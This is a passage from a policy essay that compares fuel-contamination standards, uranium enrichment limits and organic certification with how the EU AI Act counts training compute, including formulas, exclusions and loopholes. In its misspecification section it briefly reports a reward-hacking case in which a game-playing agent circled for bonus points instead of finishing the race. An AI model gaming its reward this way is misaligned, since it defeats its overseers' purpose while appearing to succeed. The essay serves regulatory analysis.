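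MPA said the fuel complied with ISO 8217. Both suppliers, Glencore and PetroChina, had tested it before selling it. Glencore had also run ASTM D7845, a test that identifies particular chemicals in marine fuel, but neither that test nor ISO 8217 covers chlorinated compounds. MPA's own inspection scheme checked more than 1,300 samples a year against ISO 8217, so taking more samples would not have helped.

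*Off specification bunkers* (2022), a briefing by the law firm Clyde & Co, describes how the testing company VPS found the contaminants. VPS used gas chromatography and mass spectrometry to separate and identify the chemicals in the vapour above a sample. Glencore's laboratory later measured about 2,000 to 15,000 parts per million of them in the fuel that Glencore had bought for blending. MPA traced the fuel to a tanker that had loaded at Khor Fakkan in the United Arab Emirates, by matching samples from the tanker with samples from affected ships. MPA found no evidence that either supplier had contaminated the fuel on purpose.

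MPA and the Singapore Shipping Association then brought together engine makers, laboratories, suppliers and shipowners to decide which chemicals to add to the tests. This led to MPA's *Adoption of Testing Enhancements for Marine Fuel* (2024), a circular that set a new limit of 50 mg/kg on organic chlorine in heavy fuel, measured using EN 14077. It became compulsory on 1 June 2024, a little over two years after the first reports. Suppliers must test each batch after blending and before loading it onto the delivery barge.

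The incident led to a new limit on total organic chlorine, which covers any chlorinated organic compound, including ones nobody has yet found in fuel. A contaminant without chlorine could still get through. Chlorine makes up about 72 percent of dichloroethane by mass and 86 percent of tetrachloroethylene. If these two compounds made up the contamination, Glencore's purchases contained roughly 30 to 250 times as much chlorine as the limit now allows.

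The expert group also wanted fuel to be free of three plastics, including polystyrene. No standard test for them existed, so MPA only recommended that suppliers check for them and keep records. As with engine deposits in EN 590, people knew about the hazard but could not write an enforceable limit.

### Petrol in Britain

In late February and early March 2007, thousands of cars broke down in Britain, mainly in the south and east of England. Most were running on unleaded petrol from supermarkets. The Science Media Centre's *scientists and engineers comment on news of contaminated fuel* quoted five experts, two of whom raised ethanol as a possible cause. The petrol standard, EN 228, allowed ethanol up to a limit. Another pointed to silicon, which in large amounts could damage the oxygen sensors that help the engine control its mixture of fuel and air.

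The cause was silicon. Harrison and Watts (2007), in *Supermarkets face £10 million bad fuel bill*, traced it to an additive used by Harvest Energy, a fuel supplier that shared storage at a terminal in Essex. The contaminated petrol had reached 221 filling stations. Silicon compounds are normally added to diesel to prevent foaming, and diesel engines of the time did not use the sensors that silicon damaged in petrol cars.

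It is harder to establish whether the petrol had passed its standard tests. Greenergy, which supplied Tesco and Morrisons, said extensive tests had shown the petrol to be fully compliant, in a statement reproduced in a post on the motoring forum GTPlanet. According to a BBC report archived in News Sniffer's *Silicon found in petrol samples*, tests for the two supermarkets had found no fault at that point. These are the sellers' own accounts, and no independent laboratory appears to have published a full set of EN 228 results for the contaminated tanks.

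Local trading standards officers in Cambridgeshire had petrol from an affected car analysed at a forensic laboratory, which found silicon. According to an analysis in the trade magazine Forecourt Trader, the industry announced only afterwards that four storage tanks were contaminated. Autocar reported that Tesco's own later tests found "significant silicon contamination". Tesco may not have looked for silicon the first time. Harvest Energy itself later pressed for a silicon limit, according to Forecourt Trader's *Harvest in push for silicon standard*. This suggests that EN 228 did not have one. The petrol probably passed the tests that the standard required, but the evidence for this is much weaker than in the Singapore case.

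### A general ban on harmful material

Fuel standards partly address unlisted contaminants. Clause 5 of ISO 8217, quoted by Clyde & Co, bans "any material that renders the fuel unacceptable for use in marine applications". MARPOL, an international treaty on pollution from ships, similarly bans substances that endanger a ship or impair its machinery. Neither rule lists the substances it bans. EN 590 is less strict about additives and recommends ones "without known harmful side-effects".

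The fuel in Singapore had therefore met every numerical limit in ISO 8217 while arguably breaking clause 5. MPA's statement that the fuel complied makes sense only if it refers to those limits. Clause 5 is hard for a laboratory to apply because it does not specify which substances to look for, how much of each is acceptable or which test method to use. Two laboratories could both follow it carefully and test for entirely different things.

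A buyer can use the clause in court, since by then there is usually a damaged engine and a suspect chemical, but winning is still difficult. Clyde & Co warns that the buyer must show that this fuel caused the damage, and the supplier can blame an earlier delivery, poor maintenance or the mixing of incompatible fuels. Many contracts also require complaints within 7 to 30 days of delivery, which may be before the damage appears. A shipowner who finds the contamination in time risks engine damage by burning the fuel, but if they remove it, the supplier may argue that the expense was unnecessary.

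A regulator can enforce a general duty more easily with evidence of what the supplier knew. Glencore's licence required it to ensure that none of its fuel was contaminated. Its laboratory reported the chlorinated compounds between 21 and 23 March 2022, yet Glencore went on supplying fuel blended with the contaminated product, to 24 ships, until 1 April. MPA suspended the licence for two months. PetroChina had stopped deliveries by 19 March, promptly after receiving its own results, and MPA took no action against it. Neither company was penalised for the contaminated fuel it had supplied before receiving its results.

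A similar clause for AI training could ban any data that makes a model dangerous. It might help a court or regulator deal with a developer who knew about a problem and carried on. But it would give a developer who wanted to check a dataset before training no more guidance than clause 5 gives a laboratory.

### Learning from damage

A laboratory that tests for a list of hazards will find only the hazards on the list. Fuel suppliers and their customers can tolerate this because the damage has usually been easy to notice and possible to trace. Engines lost power or stopped, and investigators could compare northern Germany with the south, or match fuel from a ship with fuel from a tanker. The damage was also limited, since a garage can replace an injector and a ship can pump out bad fuel. Harrison and Watts put the supermarkets' bill at £10 million, a large sum, but one that companies could pay.

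Problems in training data may be harder to learn from than problems in fuel. A model could acquire a harmful ability or habit that appears only in response to rare requests, long after release. Tracing it to particular documents among trillions of tokens would be much harder than tracing chlorine to a tanker, and there might be no comparable model trained without those documents. If the developer had published the model's parameters, nobody could recall every copy. A committee that added entries to its standard only after damage, as CEN did with particles, could be too late to prevent the most serious harms.

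The sulphur limits are a more useful precedent. The EU required fuel with at most 10 mg/kg of sulphur to be on sale from 2005, before most cars on the road needed it, because engineers already knew that sulphur damages catalysts.

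## What a property needs before a standard can rest on it

Setting an input standard for any product requires the kind of knowledge that engineers had about sulphur. The argument for such a standard has six premises, each open to a serious objection. If all six hold, a regulator can allow any input that passes the tests without examining what people make from it.

1. *A sample represents the whole.* This fails when the harm is concentrated in a small part of the whole. Suppose one sack in 10,000 in a very large consignment of animal feed is poisonous. A random sample of 100 sacks will miss the poison 99 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance of finding a bad sack, an inspector must open about 30,000 (roughly 3/*p*, where *p* is the share of bad sacks).
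2. *A reference test gives the same answer in different hands.* Laboratories can agree with each other and still be wrong. A committee that needs agreement may also choose a property because it is easy to measure, when a less convenient one matters more.
3. *A stable mechanism links the property to the harm.* Harm often depends on the quantity and the use as well. Ammonium nitrate is both a fertiliser and an ingredient of explosives, and a chemical analysis cannot show which use the buyer has in mind.
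4. *Nobody can cheaply reach the same result with inputs outside the rule.* A rule gives people a reason to look for substitutes. If nobody used any before the rule, that is weak evidence about what will happen afterwards.
5. *The important hazards are on the list.* No test can show that a list is complete. The contaminated ship fuel in Singapore met every numerical limit.
6. *The committee revises the standard faster than the technology changes.* *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article, disputes the common view that rapid technological change demands equally rapid lawmaking. It has a point about general duties: a duty to take reasonable care can cover a new machine without amendment. A numerical limit is less adaptable.

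Sulphur in diesel meets nearly all of these premises. The fuel mixes evenly, the test has a published reproducibility, and the chemistry that spoils a catalyst does not change from year to year. Premise 4 is easy to meet because nobody wants sulphur in diesel. Refiners leave it in only to save the cost of removing it, so they have no reason to look for another ingredient with the same effect. The weak point is premise 5, which concerns the whole list of properties, because EN 590's list did not include a particle count until 2025.

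### Uranium enrichment

With uranium, some people want the property that the rule restricts, which is enrichment. About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and most power reactors use fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 percent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its safeguards glossary classifies uranium enriched to 20 percent or more as "direct use material", meaning that it could go into a nuclear explosive without further enrichment.

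Laboratories can measure uranium enrichment very precisely. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists the uncertainties that an ordinary laboratory should achieve. For low-enriched uranium, the target is 0.14 percent of the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238, or about 0.02 percentage points of enrichment near the 20 percent line. Many designers of new reactors want fuel enriched to 19.75 percent, which a laboratory can easily distinguish from 20 percent because the gap is more than ten times the uncertainty.

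How well a sample represents the whole depends on the form of the material, even when the element and the property being measured are the same. The IAEA puts random sampling error at 0.05 percent for uranium oxide pellets and 10 percent for "dirty" scrap, which is rejected material that may need cleaning before reuse.

The physics of a chain reaction is stable too, but it does not set a sharp boundary at 20 percent enrichment. *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* (Kemp, Lyman and colleagues, 2024) traces the history of that line. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission concluded from weapons-laboratory studies that uranium enriched below 10 percent could not be used in a weapon in any quantity, but that a large enough quantity enriched to between 10 and 20 percent could. The commission still allowed exports of uranium enriched up to 20 percent, partly because less enriched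 fuel would have made reactors more expensive, but it limited them to quantities too small for a weapon. Later American security rules exempted any quantity below 20 percent, so the limit depended on enrichment alone.

This mattered little while such fuel went mainly to research reactors, which use small amounts, but some of the new designs need hundreds or thousands of kilograms each. Kemp and colleagues therefore recommend restricting power-reactor fuel to less than 10 to 12 percent enrichment, or guarding large quantities of anything more enriched as strictly as weapons material.

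In *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium* (2024), Cosgrove and Read find the case for a lower limit unconvincing. They argue that the limit should be set by weighing risks against benefits, and that lowering it would do real damage to nuclear technology. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, objected that Kemp and colleagues had called for an official review while announcing what it should conclude. In January 2025 the head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration said that reactor type and the fuel's quantity and form matter as well as its enrichment. According to IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), the agency planned to commission a study from the National Academies.

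Nobody in this dispute doubts the measurements. Two laboratories could agree on a sample's enrichment to the second decimal place while their governments disagreed about whether to allow it. Laboratories can use a good reference test to determine whether a batch is over the limit, but not to decide where the limit should be.

An enrichment limit would also be inadequate on its own, because weapons can be made from plutonium too. Reactors produce it by irradiating uranium, and the IAEA counts nearly all plutonium as direct use material. A state with an enrichment plant could also enrich permitted fuel further, since most of the work of reaching weapons grade is complete by 20 percent. The IAEA therefore treats plutonium as a separate type of material and also tracks quantities. Operators measure what enters and leaves each area, inspectors check the records independently, and both compare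 any missing amount with the measurement uncertainty.

The list of materials also has gaps. Neptunium and americium could be used in an explosive, but the IAEA's statute does not name them, so the agency monitors them under a separate scheme. The IAEA's board can add materials to the statutory list, but under the standard safeguards agreement an addition binds a state only once that state accepts it. Revision this slow is tolerable for uranium because its properties stay the same even when its uses change, but it would be unworkable for a fast-moving technology.

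### Organic food

The label "organic" describes how a farmer grew a crop, so regulators certify the farm and its methods. No laboratory test can establish that a carrot is organic, because a crop grown with synthetic fertiliser may be chemically almost indistinguishable from one grown with manure. Pesticide residue is also unreliable evidence, since a conventional crop may have no detectable residue by harvest and an organic one may have traces that drifted from a neighbouring field.

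In the United States, farmers must keep prohibited substances off the land for three years before the first organic harvest. They write a plan, keep records and are inspected every year. Certifiers also test samples from at least 5 percent of the farms and businesses they certify. If a pesticide residue exceeds 5 percent of the level allowed in ordinary food, the farmer cannot sell the crop as organic. These tests can expose some cheats, but a clean result does not prove that the food is organic.

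Certification depends heavily on honest records. Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer, sold more than $142 million of grain as organic between 2010 and 2017, most of it fraudulently. He had some certified fields, which made the sales look plausible. One defence is to compare what a farm sells with what its certified land could have produced, much as the IAEA balances its accounts of uranium. American rules have required certifiers to make this comparison at inspections since March 2024.

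### Four kinds of rule

Organic certification is a rule on process, and the sulphur limit is a rule on inputs. Regulators can also set rules on outcomes or on a firm's management. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three of these four types. "Technology-based" rules prescribe equipment or steps, "performance-based" rules set a result, and "management-based" rules require a firm to analyse its own risks and plan for them. They have no separate category for inputs, but in a footnote they treat measuring inputs as a way of assessing outcomes when inputs reliably predict outcomes. For example, a regulator can calculate a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, without measuring them at the chimney.

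| Rule on | What the regulator checks | Example | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | what goes in | sulphur in diesel | inputs reliably predict the harm |
| Process | equipment used or steps followed | organic farming | firms work in similar ways and their technology is stable |
| Outcomes | what comes out | exhaust emissions | the result is cheap to measure |
| Management | the firm's plans and records | food-safety plans | results are hard to measure and firms differ widely |

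The same standard can belong in two rows. EN 590 is a rule on inputs for a car but a rule on outcomes for a refinery, because it limits the sulphur in the finished fuel and lets the refiner decide how to remove it.

Coglianese and Lazer decide when to use process, outcome or management rules by asking how cheaply the government can measure the result, and how much firms differ from each other and change over time. If results are easy to measure, a rule on outcomes usually costs less than a rule on process, because each firm can find its own cheapest method. If results are hard to measure but firms are alike, the government can work out a good method once and require it of everyone. Management rules are for cases where the government can neither measure the result well nor prescribe one method for all firms.

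Food safety was such a case. American meat inspectors had relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, which rarely reveals bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry firms to identify the hazards at each stage of processing and the points where they could control them. The firm sets a limit for each point, monitors it and records what it does when something goes wrong. Inspectors can review the records and take their own samples. This system has numerical limits, as EN 590 does, but each firm sets them for its own plant.

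Firms may write good plans and ignore them. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals required firms to plan how to use less of them, but not to carry out the plans. Coglianese and Lazer accept that firms will probably not implement expensive plans unless the regulator can make them. A management rule therefore needs someone outside the firm who can judge whether a plan is adequate, which is difficult when the firm knows far more about the risks.

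A manufacturer can defeat a rule on outcomes, even though such a rule addresses the harm itself. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the exhaust controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had come across the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

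The input rule had worked, in that low-sulphur fuel made effective exhaust controls possible. But it could not ensure that Volkswagen used them, and the harm occurred anyway. The sulphur content of a diesel sample, however, does not fall because someone is testing it. A supplier can cheat by drawing the sample from a cleaner tank, but independent sampling deals with that fairly well. The EU has tried to make its outcome test harder for cars to recognise by requiring new types of car, since 2017, to also pass a test on the road, where conditions vary.

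### When a rule misses its purpose

Volkswagen broke the law, but people can also defeat a rule's purpose while obeying its wording, or obey it at great cost without serving its purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the legal research institute LawAI, takes its title from a similar problem in AI safety. For example, in 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, assuming it would have to race well to score. The program learned to score more by circling endlessly and hitting the same bonuses, without finishing the course.

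The article compares three aspects of a legal rule: its purpose, its wording with the measures it relies on, and its effects once officials and courts apply it. Governance misspecification occurs when those effects fail to serve the purpose because the rule depends on a poor proxy. ("Specification" has a wider meaning here than a list of limits and tests.)

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule banning vehicles from a park. The rule is ambiguous because a car is plainly a vehicle, but a bicycle or a toy car is debatable. A longer definition might solve that, but even a perfect definition of "vehicle" would not fix misspecification, where the rule doesn't match its purpose. The ban is overinclusive if its purpose is to protect visitors from diesel fumes, because it keeps out electric cars, and underinclusive if its purpose is to prevent loud music, because people can carry speakers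 in.

Some mismatch between a rule and its purpose is usually worth accepting. The article borrows an example from another legal philosopher, Frederick Schauer: a speed limit of 55 miles an hour is easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, although some people drive safely at 60 and dangerously at 50. But the mismatch can grow until the rule barely serves its purpose. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 put royalties on digital recorders, but its definition of a digital musical recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When portable MP3 players that copied music from computers appeared, a court held that the Act did not cover them, while recognising that this would largely destroy the law. The Act failed on premise 4, since passing the music through a computer was an easy way around it.

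American export controls on supercomputers failed more gradually. The government defined a supercomputer by its speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials raised the threshold six times, from 195 in 1991 to 85,000 by the end of 2000, roughly doubling it every year. But by the late 1990s, buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. No threshold for a single machine could stop them, yet the government kept using the measure until 2006.

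LawAI recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, reviewing the rule regularly and giving agencies the power to update it quickly. It acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence on whether purpose clauses work, and that agencies often treat reviews as a formality. A purpose clause is likely to help a court more than a laboratory, which still needs to know what to measure. Bommasani and colleagues usefully add that policymakers should be able to replace the metric as well as adjust the threshold. The supercomputer controls, for example, needed a new metric for years before they got one.

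### Which premises a regulator can relax

Any rule that permits or forbids an input based on a measurement needs a reproducible test and a stable link between the measured property and harm. Nobody can settle whether a batch complies without the test, and compliance hardly matters if the property isn't linked to harm. The test can be imprecise if the limit is far below the level that causes harm. The link can be loose if failing the test has mild consequences, as Heim and Koessler argued. A property that is good enough for a trigger may therefore be much too crude for a ceiling.

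If there is no reproducible test of the product, the regulator can certify the process, as with organic food, or require firms to manage the risk. If the property does not track the harm, measuring it better will not help, so the regulator has to find another property or test the outcome, preferably under conditions the firm cannot predict.

Premise 4 is necessary wherever people want what the rule restricts. A regulator can deal with a few known substitutes by adding them to the list, as the IAEA does with plutonium. If there are many substitutes, or people keep inventing new ones, a rule on outcomes is more promising because it applies whichever substitute they use.

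The premise about sampling is the easiest to relax. An inspector can take more samples, test every item or trace each item back to its source, and the main obstacle is cost. The list of hazards can also be incomplete if damage is as easy to notice and contain as it has usually been with fuel, because a general ban on harmful material and a duty to report incidents then cover some of the gaps. If damage is harder to notice or contain, the regulator also needs to test the finished product before anyone uses it.

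Slow revision of a standard does little harm unless a new technology weakens the link between the regulated property and harm, creates a cheap substitute, or introduces a hazard that is not on the list. Where such changes are likely, a legislature can give limits an expiry date or let an agency amend them quickly. The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and the chipmaker Nvidia redesigned two of its chips to comply. In October 2023 the department amended the rule to cover the redesigned chips, and the amendment took effect within a week of its announcement. But Nvidia had already been selling the redesigned chips in China, and the amendment did not affect those already sold.

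## How training compute is counted

Compute is the input to AI training that most resembles sulphur in diesel, because it can be expressed as a single number with a unit. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how to count it. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the AI Act on them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's powers to inspect models and fine their providers took effect on 2 August 2026. Under the Act, a provider is the company that puts a model on the EU market.

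The annex describes two methods of counting training compute, one based on the chips and the other on the model. It matters most to providers whose training compute is near 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk.

### Counting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

- *C* is the training compute, in FLOP.
- *N* is the number of chips.
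- *L* is the time they are in use, in seconds.
- *H* is the peak theoretical speed of one chip, in FLOP per second. If the developer mixes types of chip, *H* is an average weighted by the number of each type.
- *U* is the utilisation, the average share of peak speed that the chips achieve.

If the number of chips changes during a run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

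Take 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which fit in two ordinary AI servers. The annex uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second for this chip, and a week has 604,800 seconds. At full utilisation, a week's compute is

16 × 604,800 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 1 ≈ 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

Real runs fall well short of this because the chips sometimes wait for data and for one another. At 40 percent utilisation, the 16 chips perform about 3.8 × 10²¹ operations in a week and would need about 50 years to reach 10²⁵.

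A developer can read *N* and *L* from its own records and *H* from the chip's datasheet, so utilisation, *U*, is usually the least certain term. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) that Heim also worked on, gives a typical range of 20 to 60 percent for language-model training. In one of the annex's examples, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. The Commission assumed 50 percent utilisation and arrived at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The result would have been 5.3 × 10²³ at 40 percent and 7.9 × 10²³ at 60 percent.

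### Counting from the model

The architecture method needs no information about chips. For many language models, the annex allows this approximation:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. A token counts every time the model trains on it, so 61 billion tokens used 164 times count as about 10 trillion.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. When the model processes a token, it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation, which adds 4.

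One model in the annex has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

The 16 H100s in the earlier example, at 40 percent utilisation, would take about 20 weeks to do this.

The formula leaves out most of the computation for attention, the step in which the model relates the tokens in a text to one another. This computation grows with the length of the text, but the omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, Erben and colleagues give 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations by the simple formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ by a detailed count, a difference of about 6 percent.

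The annex limits the formula to "large" models to exclude cases where attention matters more, but its definition of large appears to contain a mistake. It compares the number of parameters with one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the model's input, so a model with a billion parameters would pass even if it read a million tokens at once. The 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues that the annex cites for the formula instead compares one-twelfth of the number of tokens with the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token). Widths are typically in the thousands, so a model trained mainly on very long texts could pass the annex's test even though the formula badly undercounts its compute.

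### Do the two methods agree?

The Commission's AI Office (2025) counted one small model's training compute both ways in its consultation draft of the guidelines. It got 1.98 × 10²² FLOP from the architecture and 2.1 × 10²² FLOP from the hardware. The final annex has no example that uses both methods on the same model.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They consider this fairly good agreement. It may be close enough for thresholds that differ by factors of ten, but it would not be close enough for fuel testing.

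Even close agreement between the two methods can be misleading. Developers often calculate utilisation by dividing the number of tokens they processed per second by the number the chips could have processed at peak speed. They calculate that peak number from the model's architecture, usually using the factor of 6. If a developer puts this utilisation into the hardware formula, *N* × *L* × *H* × *U* equals 6 × *P* × *D* by construction, so the hardware formula doesn't provide an independent check. That would need a utilisation figure from the chips' counters.

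### What goes into the total

Both formulas give the compute of a stretch of training, and the annex has two definitions of which computations to count. For an ordinary general-purpose model, only computation that directly contributes to changing the parameters counts. To decide whether a model exceeds 10²⁵, the provider must add up "cumulative" compute, which as a general rule includes everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. The table shows how the annex applies the cumulative definition.

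| Computation | Does it count? | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | yes | usually the largest part |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including what the developer discards | yes | can exceed the cost of training on the data |
| Training models whose parameters are merged into the new one or used as its starting point | yes | adds the compute of each model |
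| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | need not | removes the whole cost of generation |
| Training the parent model in distillation | need not | can remove most of the compute behind a small model |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | need not | depends on their size |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | need not | can remove a large part of a project's compute |
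| Testing the finished model | need not | usually small |
| Recomputing results to save memory | need not | removes up to about a quarter of the operations performed |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates. In the annex's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. Suppose the model that generates the samples has the same number of parameters, *P*, as the one being trained. Generating a token takes about 2*P* operations, and training on it takes 6*P*. The developer generates ten tokens for every one it keeps, so the total per token kept is 20*P* + 6*P* = 26*P*. Counting only the samples it keeps would give 8*P*.

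If the same dataset is publicly accessible, the developer can leave out the compute used to generate it, and the total drops to 6*P*. The Commission allows this because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. The rule is fair to a developer who finds the data on the internet, but a developer who generated the data and then published it could apparently cut its compute count by more than three-quarters without changing the model.

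Merging models can make the compute count overstate their capabilities. If a developer trains two models with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and averages their parameters, the merged model has a count of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and crosses the threshold. Erben and colleagues note that merging generally raises capabilities much less than compute. They recommend counting the compute of any shared ancestor only once.

For distillation, the annex lists the compute used to train the parent (or teacher) model among the things a provider need not include. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm summary from Technology's Legal Edge, states instead that this compute counts. The compute that the parent uses to generate the training data does count if the data is private.

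Suppose a parent model with 400 billion parameters was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The parent then generates a trillion tokens (8 × 10²³ FLOP), and a new model with 8 billion parameters is trained on them (4.8 × 10²² FLOP). The new model's official total is the sum of the last two figures, about 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Including the parent's training would make the total more than 40 times as large.

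Reward models score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The annex excludes the training of reward models, but generating the attempts would seem to count under the general rule, because they are private generated data. This can easily take most of the compute. According to Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to choose each move and about 10¹¹ to train on it, so a count limited to the training step would have missed more than 99 percent of the computation.

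Compute used in failed experiments is not counted if the experiments improve the model only through "lessons learnt by humans". It is unclear whether this exemption applies when an AI system runs the experiments and learns the lessons.

Recomputation saves memory during training. Training software needs many intermediate results twice, once when the model makes its prediction and again when the software adjusts the parameters. Instead of storing them all, it can discard some and recalculate them later. In the extreme case, this repeats the whole prediction step and raises the total from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token. A count based on chip activity includes this extra work, which the provider may subtract, while the architecture formula already excludes it.

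The exclusions are also optional, so two providers could follow the annex, train identical models and report different totals because one included its failed experiments and the other left them out. Some exclusions are also hard to apply under the hardware method. Erben and colleagues point out that current tools cannot separate the utilisation of two processes that share a chip, so a developer would have to run the excluded work on separate machines. They therefore advise regulators not to exclude particular techniques.

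### Seven principles for a fuller count

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier start from the assumption that developers will exploit a narrow definition. Their seven principles cover both compute and money:

1. Count everything the developer spends in producing the final system, including work on data and the training of parent models.
2. Leave out the cost of existing resources that are openly available.
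3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, if it does not also make the model more capable.
4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical.
5. Require an itemised report, open to audit, that justifies each estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that exceeding either one triggers the requirements.
7. Update the thresholds and the accounting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

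The main example Casper and his co-authors give for the first principle is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted training budget of $6 million. The developer produced it partly by distilling another of its models, DeepSeek-R1, and the $6 million did not include R1's training. Casper and his co-authors credited the Commission's draft with counting parent models, but the final annex does not count them.

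The second principle resembles the annex's exemption for public synthetic data. To close the loophole, the three authors suggest that regulators might still count anything the developer itself released shortly before starting work on the new model, for example in the previous six months.

The third principle is harder to put into practice. The annex excludes safety tests, but a developer who trains a model to refuse criminal requests is changing its parameters and must count that computation. Casper and his co-authors would exempt it to avoid discouraging such work. Erben and colleagues oppose such exemptions because safety techniques can also make a model more capable, and the two effects are often hard to separate. Their argument is probably the better one for now, since safety fine-tuning has generally been a small part of total training compute and an exemption would encourage developers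 to label other training as safety work.

The sixth principle deals with substitution between human-written and model-written data. Human-written data is expensive but uses almost no compute, whereas a model can produce data cheaply by using a lot of compute. A developer near one threshold could switch between them, but a second threshold makes switching less rewarding.

### The 30 percent margin

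A provider can use any estimation method if, in its own best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure it reports. It must document its assumptions and uncertainties. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law-firm summary, describes this as a requirement of accuracy within a 30 percent margin, which sounds stricter than it is because the annex lets the provider judge the accuracy. The draft set a narrower tolerance, presuming approximations valid if they changed the result by less than 5 percent.

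If a provider reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a 30% margin either way means the true value could be between 5.6 × 10²⁴ and 1.04 × 10²⁵, and the upper end of that range is above the threshold. Any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵ has the same uncertainty, and the annex has no rule on whether to resolve it in the provider's favor.

The Commission chose its 30 percent margin to allow for the difficulty of estimating compute, particularly before training is complete. The margin resembles the reproducibility of a fuel test, *R*, but laboratories measure *R* in blind trials. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent trial for compute, in which several teams would independently calculate the total from the same logs and model description. Without a measured *R*, EN 590's 0.59*R* rule cannot be applied to compute.

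The JRC study's comparison of 23 models is the closest thing to such a trial. It found an average gap of more than 30 percent between the two methods, and a provider may choose either. Erben and colleagues propose requiring providers to report both estimates and using their geometric mean, the square root of their product. For estimates of 1.0 and 1.4, the mean is about 1.18. This would stop a provider from choosing the lower figure, but it would not correct an error common to both. The study is also inconsistent about which mean to use, since its main text recommends the geometric mean and its annex the harmonic mean.

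An error of 30 percent matters little if the threshold only triggers further evaluation. The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and at that rate 30 percent is about two months of growth. The error would matter more if the threshold were a ceiling above which training was forbidden. A developer just below the ceiling would have an incentive to use the whole margin of error, and a regulator would need a way to show that the developer had exceeded the ceiling.

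### Mixture-of-experts models and other hard cases

Many recent language models use a mixture-of-experts design. Such a model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so most of its parameters are not used for any given token.

Suppose a model of this kind has 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP if all the parameters are counted, which is far above the EU threshold, and 3.6 × 10²⁴ if only the active ones are counted, which is well below it. The smaller figure is much closer to the number of operations the chips perform, and Erben and colleagues recommend using it.

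The AI Office draft defined *P* as the number of parameters active for each token. The Commission's final annex defines *P* as the total number of parameters but restricts the formula to dense models, in which every parameter is always active. For a mixture-of-experts model, the provider must use a more general definition, which multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. A provider who applied the dense-model formula to a mixture-of-experts model would overstate its training compute, in this example by a factor of 15.

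A developer can also assemble the experts from models that already exist. If ten models each took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the annex would count the compute for all ten, for a total of at least 10²⁶. The JRC study would count only the largest figure, 10²⁵, because combining models mostly draws on abilities they already have. It notes that a developer could exploit this by hiding compute in several slightly smaller models, although it found no evidence that anyone had done so.

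Some developers set half of a model's parameters to zero in a regular pattern that lets chips skip them. The JRC study would count only the operations on the remaining parameters. Casper and his co-authors would also count multiplications by zero whenever the hardware carries them out. Freezing some parameters while training the rest makes a smaller difference, because each frozen parameter still takes about four operations per token instead of six.

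The study also disagrees with the Commission on synthetic data. It would exclude the compute used to generate any data that could be reused to train other models, partly so that a company that makes its own data is treated like one that buys it. The study acknowledges that this fits poorly with the AI Act, whose recital 111 includes synthetic data generation in cumulative compute.

### An operation is partly a convention

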